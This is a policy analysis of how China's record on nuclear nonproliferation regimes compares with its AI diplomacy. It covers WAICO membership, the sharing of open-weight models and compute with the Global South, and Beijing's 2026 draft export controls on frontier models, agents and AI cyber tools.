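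China works within the Nuclear Suppliers Group but stays outside the other three export control groups. Its State Council Information Office says China takes part in revising the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and control lists and "maintains contacts" with the other three, which it urges to stay technical and not interfere with normal trade. It does not call for abolishing any of the groups.

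### India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China has used its membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to oppose India's entry. India applied in May 2016 with American support, but its application stalled. The group decides by consensus, so one member can block an applicant. China said that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the group should agree on non-discriminatory criteria for all non-signatories before considering individual applications.

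Indian officials publicly blamed procedural hurdles raised by "one country". Critics of China think it was protecting Pakistan, its close partner, which is also outside the treaty and applied in the same month. A single criterion for all countries outside the treaty would have to admit both or neither. India already had most of the commercial benefit of membership, because the group had exempted it from its main trade restriction in 2008. Joining would mainly have given India a vote on the rules and, because the group decides by consensus, the power to keep Pakistan out.

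China's stated ground had some basis, since the group does consider whether an applicant belongs to the treaty, and several other members wanted to discuss criteria first. But China has been more relaxed about the group's rules when selling to Pakistan. Since 1992 the guidelines have barred reactor sales to countries outside the treaty unless all their nuclear facilities are under inspection. In 2010 it emerged that China would build two more reactors in Pakistan, and Beijing argued that an agreement from before it joined the group covered them. Washington disagreed, but the project went ahead, with the two reactors under inspection.

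India does not vote with China on access to technology. In 2024 it opposed the paragraph against undue restrictions and the one encouraging further talks, and it abstained on the resolution as a whole. By then it had joined the other three supplier groups. A country may lose interest in abolishing an exclusive arrangement once it has joined, which is roughly what happened to China with the nuclear treaty.

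### Submarines for Australia

In September 2021, the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership. The submarines would carry conventional weapons, but their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. China's State Council Information Office calls this the first transfer of such reactors and fuel from nuclear-weapon states to a state without nuclear weapons, and says it "runs counter to the object and purpose" of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China wants all members of the International Atomic Energy Agency to discuss how to inspect the fuel and to decide by consensus. In October 2021, a month after the AUKUS announcement, China submitted its first peaceful-uses resolution. An observer quoted by Huang contrasted the two, calling AUKUS a typical "non-peaceful military exchange".

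The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, and the standard inspection agreement lets a state exempt nuclear material from routine inspection for non-explosive military uses, under an arrangement with the agency. The AUKUS governments say that Australia will receive sealed reactors that never need refueling, will not enrich uranium, and will work out the inspection terms with the agency. Critics say that China's real objection is to more capable submarines in waters where its navy operates, and that its demand for consensus would give it a veto.

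Both accounts are probably right. China would dislike the submarines even if they ran on diesel, but its nonproliferation argument is also a good one, and some Western specialists share its worry about precedent. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, wrote within days of the announcement that another country could use the same gap to remove uranium from inspection and build a bomb.

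### The Japanese listings of 2026

The argument is harder to find in the Japanese case. On 24 February 2026 the commerce ministry barred Chinese exporters from selling dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations, including several Mitsubishi companies, the National Defense Academy and the space agency, JAXA. The notice, reproduced in the ministry's *商务部:将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), cites national security and "international obligations such as nonproliferation" (履行防扩散等国际义务). On 29 June the ministry's *MOFCOM Announcement No. 27 of 2026* (2026) listed 20 more organisations for the same reasons. The ban also applies to people and companies outside China that pass on Chinese-made dual-use goods to them, much like the American rules that Beijing objects to.

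The ministry says the listed organisations help strengthen Japan's military, but it does not name the obligation it is meeting. The nuclear treaty bars China from helping Japan make nuclear weapons, but not from selling parts to a Japanese shipyard or space agency. Chinese officials had said in January that their curbs on Japan were meant to stop it from rearming and seeking nuclear weapons.

On the same day in June, the ministry put another 20 Japanese companies on a watch list, saying that it could not verify who would use the goods or for what. Exporters must assess the risk and promise in writing that the goods will not help Japan's military. The list includes two civilian nuclear fuel companies, Mitsubishi Nuclear Fuel and Japan Nuclear Fuel, according to a July 2026 bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. The watch-list notice does not mention nonproliferation, though such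 a concern would be easier to explain for Japan Nuclear Fuel than for a shipyard. Japan Nuclear Fuel enriches uranium and owns a plant designed to extract plutonium from spent fuel.

Critics see the listings as pressure in a political dispute that began in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. The choice of targets supports this view, since most of the organisations on the February and June control lists build or study ordinary military equipment. When Washington does something similar, China calls it an abuse of export controls. Beijing could reply that it was restricting a rival's military and that peaceful users remain free to buy, but Washington defends its chip controls in much the same way.

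### What the white paper says about AI

The 2025 white paper applies the same two principles to AI in a chapter on security in new fields. It discusses AI mainly as a military technology. China's State Council Information Office says humans must keep control of weapons systems, and asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent in developing and using military AI. The office also opposes overextending national security, and wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that all countries have the right to develop and use technologies for peaceful purposes. The 2023 claim about AI did not include the words "for peaceful purposes", which make the right look more like the one in the nuclear treaty.

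In the next paragraph, the last on military AI, the government says it "takes necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks". So Beijing already thinks some AI can proliferate. It does not say whether it means proliferation to terrorists or other states, which is the main thing one would need to know for a nonproliferation bargain.

### A rule for others, and how far it would carry over

China's nuclear record suggests that it fairly consistently accepts limits on a dangerous technology if they come from a treaty or UN body in which every state has a seat, apply to categories of activity rather than named countries, and leave its own position intact. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example, since it names no country but sets a cut-off date that makes China one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. On India and AUKUS, China asked for general criteria and decisions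 by consensus, both of which also protected its interests. The chemical weapons treaty shows that China can accept quite intrusive inspections, though that treaty gives no state a special status to lose.

China's treatment of Japan does not fit this rule. China acted alone and named its targets, relying on the sovereign right over exports that it reserved in the 2024 working paper. It seems to want universal rules for what other countries may withhold from it, while deciding for itself what to withhold from them. Most large exporters would like the same arrangement, but China has also sponsored four UN resolutions on the subject, which few of the others have done.

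The rule would be harder to apply to AI. A treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state, and that status would survive any decline in its capabilities, but China remains a frontier AI power only as long as its companies keep up. China also belongs to the main group of nuclear suppliers, whereas the governments that control advanced chips restrict its access to them. An AI agreement could therefore require China to help prevent others from training frontier models while it still lacked enough chips to train its own.

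The word "peaceful" would also be less useful for separating safe from dangerous activity in AI than in nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and account for its plutonium, so a state can have reactors and show that it is not building a bomb. A civilian frontier AI model can itself be dangerous, so a right to peaceful uses would protect the activity that the bargain was meant to limit, unless states agreed to define some civilian training as too dangerous.

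When China joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992, other countries had already drawn the line between states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not, so China could join while disapproving of how they had drawn it. No such line exists for frontier AI. China would have to help draw one, and then explain to the countries that voted for its resolutions why they were excluded.

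## What does China give other countries, and does it help them build frontier AI?

China already gives AI help to many of the countries that voted for its UN resolutions. They can download Chinese models, send officials on courses, use a Chinese weather-warning system and join a new organisation in Shanghai. Nearly all of this helps them use AI or adapt models trained by others rather than train a frontier model themselves, mainly because China exports few of the chips that such training needs.

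| Form of help | Use AI | Adapt a model | Train at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO membership | Perhaps, by matching buyers with suppliers | Perhaps, through joint open-source work | No |
| Courses and regional centres | Yes | A little | No |
| MAZU weather warnings | Yes, for one purpose | No | No |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Only as a shortcut for those with many chips |
| Published methods and code | A little | Yes | Yes, for those with many chips |
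| AI chips | In small numbers | In small numbers | Not so far |

### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most visible part of what China offers other countries. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with foreign minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes.

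Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement's stated purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, create a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing it, widen access to AI technologies and services, and deal with the risks together. Under Article 3, WAICO covers only civilian AI, and its members are to set up a platform that matches supply with demand, build capacity, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and cooperate on science and an "open-source ecosystem".

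None of these functions obliges a member to share chips, model weights or unpublished research. Scientific cooperation comes closest, and WAICO's work plan mentions joint research, but each member can decide how much to contribute. Magliveras's list of WAICO's purposes also leaves out the right to develop AI that China claimed for all countries in 2023.

All members sit on the Council, which makes WAICO's decisions. It tries for consensus first. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 37 members, a meeting needs 25, and if only those 25 vote, 17 votes are enough to pass a decision. China has asked for consensus in most other settings, including its 2023 Initiative, but in WAICO it has accepted a rule under which it could be outvoted. That risk seems small while most members are friendly to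 China and many hope for its help.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN might then find it hard to ignore them. That is possible, but Beijing recruited members with nearly the opposite message. Three days after the signing, Xinhua's Chinese report said that WAICO is a platform for exchange and that joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. A rule under which most members gave up frontier training would be hard to reconcile with that assurance, though Beijing could argue that the constraint was necessary.

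The membership is the other difficulty for anyone who hopes to build a nonproliferation bargain on WAICO. Eight more states signed at the end of July, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC counts Russia here) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
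| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel, India and all members of the European Union have not joined. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, expects no strongly Western-aligned country to join. More surprisingly, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined either, although all three voted for China's resolution on peaceful uses. They are among the countries outside the Western alliances with the best chance of training a model near the frontier. The conference attracted much wider interest than membership did, with official representatives from 102 countries and international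 organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, observes that most members have limited technological capabilities. Most would give up little, at least for now, by promising not to train frontier models. Russia is the main exception in ambition, since it has its own AI companies and strongly wants not to depend on anyone, but sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy chips.

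WAICO had also not started work by early November. The agreement comes into force after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start making decisions with only three members while the others wait. He expects its future to be in doubt if ratifications do not follow quickly.

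### Courses, centres and weather warnings

Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports three specific pledges that Xi Jinping made at the July conference. China will provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years. It will develop AI application centres with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

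Five thousand training places over five years is 1,000 a year, or about eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. An official who has learned what AI systems can and cannot do may write a better contract for a hospital or a tax office. But the training will not produce a frontier laboratory, because the hundreds of people at such a laboratory learned by running experiments on large clusters of chips, which they could not do in a seminar.

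Some of this was already under way. In its 2024 capacity-building plan, China promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, and the first two, in Shanghai and Beijing, each drew participants from dozens of countries. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian research institute MP-IDSA, cites a Chinese report from August 2026 on a group of just over 30 African trainees in Hangzhou. It also notes that in 2025 China and the ASEAN countries set up a centre for applying AI, and a China-BRICS centre has existed since 2024. China's weather service said in July 2025 that about 35 countries and regions were testing a version of MAZU for cities, so the promise to equip 30 may partly mean turning trials into regular use.

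These figures show activity, but Beijing has set no targets for what trainees should be able to do afterwards or what the centres should produce. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, suspects that WAICO will mostly be a container for projects China already runs with individual countries. The record so far supports her, but WAICO is only a few weeks old and has had little time to start projects of its own.

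MAZU is probably the most useful of the three pledges for its size, because an hour's warning of a flood saves lives. But recipients can use the finished system without learning how to train one.

Xi left computing power out of these pledges. In April 2025 he had told officials that AI cooperation with the Global South should include building and sharing computing power and data, according to MP-IDSA, and the planning agency's July 2026 plan mentions better access to computing power. A few thousand modern chips for African universities would have done more for local model-building than seminars, but they would have come from a supply that Chinese companies find too small for their own needs.

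### What open weights give a country

Open weights are by far the most valuable thing China gives other countries. Companies release them, with the government's encouragement. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Kimi K3 was also much cheaper to run than the leading American models.

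Xinhua puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, and each model comes in many sizes and compressed versions. What people build with the models is a better sign. A Stanford University study from December 2025, which MP-IDSA cites, found that Chinese open-weight models were overtaking American ones both in cumulative downloads and in reach among developers who build on them. The DeepSeek app had passed 125 million downloads by July 2025, after topping the charts in 140 markets, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025), but it gives its users only service access.

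Several well-known projects outside China started from the weights of Chinese models. AI Singapore, a national programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built its reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen, also in 2025. In October of that year, Airbnb's chief executive said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5.

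The Singapore case shows how much work a ready-made base saves. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

The further training used a little over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian languages:

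6 × (32 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

The adaptation took about a 360th of the computation used to train the base model. On 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, it would take about nine days. On the same chips, training the base model would take more than eight years, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 124 years. A university or a ministry in a middle-income country could afford to run 64 chips for nine days.

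Adapting the largest models is harder. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on new material, needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, because the computer must store the corrections as well as the weights. For Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, that would fill the memory of about 560 H100s. Most users would instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, which avoids most of this memory use. The resulting model would be better at Swahili or Brazilian tax law and otherwise much like the original.

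### Why fine-tuning does not lead to the next frontier model

A model's weights contain little information about how to train another model. They do not include the training text, the code that cleaned it, or a record of the experiments that failed. People who fine-tune the weights learn useful things about data and testing, but not how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for three months.

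Most of a model's knowledge also comes from its original training. Fine-tuning can teach it a language or a format, or make it better at problems whose answers a computer can check. Further gains take more and more compute, and when the original developer publishes a better base model, it usually makes sense to discard the old one and adapt the new one. By doing this, a country can stay some months behind the frontier as long as somebody keeps publishing new models, but it gets little closer to training its own.

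The Composer case is the best argument on the other side. Anysphere said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2, and its own training for the rest. A developer with plenty of chips and good data from its users can evidently improve an open base a great deal, at least in one field such as programming. Such a base might save a new entrant a year and a lot of money. But Anysphere had billions of dollars of investment and access to American chips, which few governments in the Global South can match.

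Abu Dhabi has both money and chips, and its university soon replaced the Chinese base model, Qwen, with its own. The second version of K2 Think, released in early 2026, uses a 70-billion-parameter model that the university trained from scratch. Starting with Qwen probably let the university's researchers work on reasoning sooner, but they did not learn from it how to train a model from scratch, because the university had already done that before using Qwen.

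Published research may help new entrants more than model weights do. DeepSeek has described in detail how it trained its V3 and R1 models, including how it coped with slower chips, and in February 2025 it released much of the software it uses to run large clusters. A team in Seoul or Riyadh can copy these methods and avoid some expensive mistakes. Of everything China shares, this research and software come closest to helping other countries build frontier AI, though DeepSeek makes them available to everyone, including its American competitors. They are of little use to countries without a large cluster, such as Lesotho.

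### Chips and data centres

China has long built digital infrastructure abroad. The Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road Initiative that covers networks and data centres, has become a central channel for China's dealings with the Global South on AI, according to DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026). Chinese companies also rent out cloud computing in many developing countries, which helps customers run models and fine-tune small ones.

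China seemed to have few AI chips to export in mid-2025. In June Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Huawei's behaviour abroad was consistent with a shortage. Bloomberg reported in July that the company was offering a few thousand of its older Ascend chips to customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and had not completed a sale. The same month, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that China might "eventually" produce competitive AI chips at scale, and expected it would then try to sell them around the world.

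The best-known attempt at a national system was in Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 to run DeepSeek models, but her office then withdrew the remarks. A few days earlier, the US government had warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules, which gives any buyer a reason for caution. The announced system would have had about a tenth as many chips as a three-month frontier training run on H100s, and weaker ones. Malaysia also supplies computing power to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, which rent data centres there that are full of Nvidia chips.

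Huawei's output has grown since 2025, but it still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Chinese developers want more than they can get. If Chinese officials sent 30,000 of Huawei's best chips to Brazil, Alibaba or DeepSeek would have fewer.

The United States has offered more of this kind of help, though only to a few countries. In November 2025 it authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Thirty-five thousand GB300s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. The United States, which China accuses of technology denial, has therefore allowed two possible new entrants to buy the hardware for a frontier run, and China has not supplied anyone with the same. However, Washington can attach conditions to these sales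 or stop them, and it has offered nothing comparable to Ethiopia.

The shortage of chips may also help explain a change in China's AI diplomacy. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees Beijing moving from infrastructure and its technical standards towards reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. China would have reasons to pursue this strategy even without the shortage, but an organisation in Shanghai needs almost no chips.

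### What recipients make of the offer

Few governments in the Global South are asking for help with training a frontier model. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes officials from Nairobi to Jakarta who treat AI as a practical tool for better public services and economic growth. A cheap, capable model that a ministry can run on its own machines is close to ideal for that purpose, and China's emphasis on applying AI fits what many of these governments want. They could still object to a treaty that forbids them from building a frontier model, even if they have no plans to build one.

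The warmest praise comes from members of WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thanked China for its leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The RCC, the communications body of the former Soviet states, welcomed a forum that would consider countries "actively building their own digital capacity" in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Praise at a launch ceremony is weak evidence of what a government thinks, and Kazakhstan is also seeking American technology. In November 2025 it signed a deal worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips.

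Latin American governments have been similarly practical. Brazil joined WAICO, and its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. But the region's best-known joint model, Latam-GPT, started from Meta's Llama. A Chilean research centre leads the project. African buyers also mix suppliers. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, chose Nvidia chips for the AI data centres it is building across the continent.

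Southeast Asian governments have adopted Chinese technology but not Chinese rules. MP-IDSA, drawing on an article in *The Diplomat*, says that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have based their digital regulation on their own political traditions and on EU and UN norms. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference and praised China's contribution, but Thailand was not among the 37 signatories at the start of August.

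India is the most sceptical large country in the Global South. It stayed out of WAICO, and it subsidises chips for companies such as Sarvam, which train Indian models from scratch. MP-IDSA, which India's defence ministry funds, argues that wide use of Chinese models creates "strategic dependencies" and gives Beijing more say over standards. It quotes a Chinese observer who hopes Chinese models will become the "mother ship" for everything others build on them. It also argues that foreign users give Chinese companies varied data and a place to test their products, which partly offsets the effect of American controls.

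The argument about dependence seems too strong for models a country has already downloaded. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen in Singapore, and AI Singapore's moves from Llama to Gemma to Qwen show that a competent team can switch base models within months. Dependence on the next release is more serious. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis who also contributed to the CEIAS discussion, points out that companies that give their weights away cannot charge much for them, and she doubts they will have the money to keep competing. A country that planned its public services around free Chinese models would be relying on companies with thin profits to keep publishing them. Data from abroad, meanwhile, may improve Chinese products, but it is a poor substitute for chips.

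Other critics worry about information control and safety. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a human rights group, told CEIAS that China would use WAICO to make state control of information look like normal AI governance. Blablová noted that prompts can get past the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. She thought WAICO could do some good if it led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously.

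In August 2026 she also wrote that American rules on foreign access were changing so fast that China might look like the more predictable partner. Beijing weakened that argument two months later by proposing export controls of its own. Because published models would get automatic licences, a ministry that runs published weights would notice little change at first. But a government that wanted a Chinese company to install an unpublished frontier model on its servers might have to wait for Beijing's permission.

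The proposal could also change what China can offer in negotiations. Countries now get Chinese models, courses and weather warnings without promising anything about their own AI, so offering them the same things would be a weak incentive to give up frontier training. If Beijing could decide who received its best models, access would be a stronger incentive, and countries that already rely on those models would have more to lose by refusing a deal.

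## What has China begun to withhold from other countries?

China has begun to control exports of unpublished AI technology, but it has not closed any of the main channels through which foreigners use Chinese AI. In October 2026 two ministries proposed requiring licences for the largest and best models, for advanced agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and for some chip and cluster technology. The proposal was still a draft in early December, and only a requirement to register certain exports in advance was in force. Most earlier Chinese limits were aimed more narrowly at keeping particular algorithms, people and companies out of American hands.

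### From TikTok to Manus

China bans the export of technologies in the prohibited part of its catalogue without exception, but most entries are in the restricted part and can be exported with a licence, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre. Getting a licence can be slow. The authorities have 30 working days to consider an application, and the exporter may negotiate seriously with a foreign buyer only after they approve it. The signed contract then needs its own licence.

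In August 2020 the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list. These algorithms use data about people's behaviour to choose what to show them. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had moved to force ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. The new entry meant ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale, which gave Beijing a say in the terms. ByteDance licensed the algorithm to a new American joint venture in January 2026, with Beijing's permission.

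The government has also restricted travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other outlets reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. These limits are informal, so it is hard to know how many people they cover.

The authorities went much further in the case of Manus, an AI agent that became famous in spring 2025. Its Chinese developers had not trained a frontier model, and the first version ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (南风窗, 2026), an article in a Guangdong current-affairs magazine, describes what happened next. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese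 ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities were not letting the two co-founders leave China. In April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

Beijing had in effect claimed control over a company that had already left China, because its technology came from there. Researchers at Fudan University called such departures 洗澡式出海, roughly "taking a bath on the way abroad", because the company washes off its Chinese origin before a sale.

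New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Nanfengchuang, they govern what Chinese AI companies do with their staff and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies are "core national assets" (国家核心资产). The founders of a company like Manus would now have to comply with both.

Open models were under discussion at about the same time. A legal roundtable in May 2026 proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers, which would let regulators treat a frontier model differently from a small one. The talks with Alibaba and other developers about foreign access became public in July. These discussions may have influenced the October draft, since the commerce ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand. People in most countries use Chinese open models, so restricting them would affect more of the world than the earlier cases of TikTok's algorithm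 and the sale of Manus, which mattered mainly to Americans.

### A draft, and a rule already in force

On 16 October the two ministries published a draft and imposed a temporary rule in Announcement No. 48. In the draft they proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment on the scope, the thresholds and the exemptions.

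The temporary rule applied from the day of the announcement. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must register on the commerce ministry's website and state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. This requirement applies if the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, as Manus would have done. The ministry can add other cases. The rule also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by 16 October.

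Registration is much weaker than licensing. The announcement does not require exporters to wait for approval, and companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty to register even covers technologies that the ministries intend to prohibit. Read literally, the announcement would still let a company export one of these before the new catalogue takes effect, unless another law prevented it, but the company would first have to tell the government exactly what it planned to do.

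The ministries had not published a final catalogue by early December, three weeks after comments closed. The last revision took more than six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to the final version on 15 July, the date given in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the AI entries would become final around the beginning of May 2027, and companies would have to keep registering exports until then.

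### What the ministries want to control

The main AI entries are as follows, mostly as Nanfengchuang reports them from the annex:

| Technology | Would be prohibited | Would be restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of any model that passes one of three tests |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that pass set tests of planning, teamwork or tool use |
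| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| AI chips | No entry | Some design technology |
| Computing clusters | No entry | Some technology for building or running them |

A large model qualifies for restriction if it meets any of three conditions: its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or its capability ranks among the top ten in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten, according to Nanfengchuang.

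"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concern national security, critical parts of the economy or major public interests, and important data are a broader, less sensitive class. A trained model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, so a foreign buyer could extract Chinese secrets from it. These entries protect secrets, so they would apply even to a small, mediocre model if it had been trained on core or important data.

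The draft sets unusually exact thresholds for restricting agents. An agent is restricted if it can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, breaking the work down with 80% accuracy and completing 90% of the subtasks. It is also restricted if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once with 85% consistency, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, or if it can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and combining three or more with 90% success.

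These thresholds are lower than they look. If each of 20 subtasks succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never retries, it finishes the whole chain in

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12% of attempts. An agent that usually fails at long tasks could therefore still need a licence. A good office assistant might well pass the test of tool use. The numbers also depend heavily on which tasks the exporter chooses for the test, and a company that wants to avoid a licence could choose hard ones.

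The chip entry includes design technology for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A 2.5-dimensional design places several chips side by side on a base that connects them, and a 3-dimensional design stacks them. Both let a company that cannot make its chips small enough get more performance from them, as does connecting many weaker chips into one large cluster. American chip controls have forced Chinese companies to become good at these methods, so the ministries would be restricting some of the methods that a country without the best chips would most like to learn.

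### Danger or lead?

A government worried about danger would control models that can do serious harm, regardless of how advanced they are, while one protecting a lead would control any model its rivals cannot yet match, even a harmless one. These two groups of models overlap at the frontier because new abilities usually appear first in the best models, but each of the three tests for models fits one aim better than the other.

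The top-ten test measures a model's lead over other models almost perfectly. Ten models always qualify, whether or not any of them could help build a weapon. If ten better models came out next year, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would drop off the list even though its abilities hadn't changed. Chinese developers would also need to know which ranking the ministries mean, since different rankings put different models in tenth place.

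The compute test is closer to a measure of danger because it is absolute. A model trained with 10^26 operations stays above the threshold no matter how many other models also exceed it. But as methods improve, the same compute produces more capable models, so dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold.

The parameter test is the weakest of the three as a measure of either. Most of the largest models now use only a small part of their parameters for each word, which makes them cheaper to train than their size suggests. Take a model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, this takes

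6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is about an eighth of the compute threshold. The ministries may have added the parameter test to catch models like this, since Chinese developers economise on compute. It is also the easiest of the three to check, and a company could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The cyber entries correspond much more closely to danger. They name what the technology does, and the commerce ministry has given specific reasons for them. In the official questions and answers about the draft, a ministry spokesperson said that such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure or defence systems, and that non-state actors might obtain them. These risks do not depend on the Chinese tool being the best in the world.

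The ministry's plans for revising the list suggest that the controls are meant to protect China's technological lead. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies promptly once they were no longer advanced. That rule makes sense for solar cells, but an old program for producing malicious code can still damage hospitals that have not updated their computers. The catalogue has also never been limited to dangerous technologies. Geopolitechs notes that the ministries dropped traditional Chinese architectural techniques from it in July 2025. In the same revision they added battery technologies, which CSET took as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them.

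### One model, three ways to reach Jakarta

Suppose a Chinese company has a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and a bank in Jakarta wants to use it. The model's size alone makes its core technology restricted. The company's obligations depend on how it provides the model to the bank.

The developer needs no licence from the ministry to provide access by API, online software, or small versions that run on a user's own device.

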